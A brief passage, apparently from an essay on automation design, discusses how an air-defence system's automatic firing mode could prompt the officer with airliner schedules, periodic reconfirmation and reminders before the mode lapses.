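The officer who switches the automatic mode on often has minutes or hours to decide, and the road rules fit that decision much better. The system could list the airliners due to pass, require the officer to confirm the mode again at set intervals, and send a reminder long before the mode lapsed. A lapse during an attack would be as dangerous as not firing, so even here the default would have to depend on whether missiles were expected.
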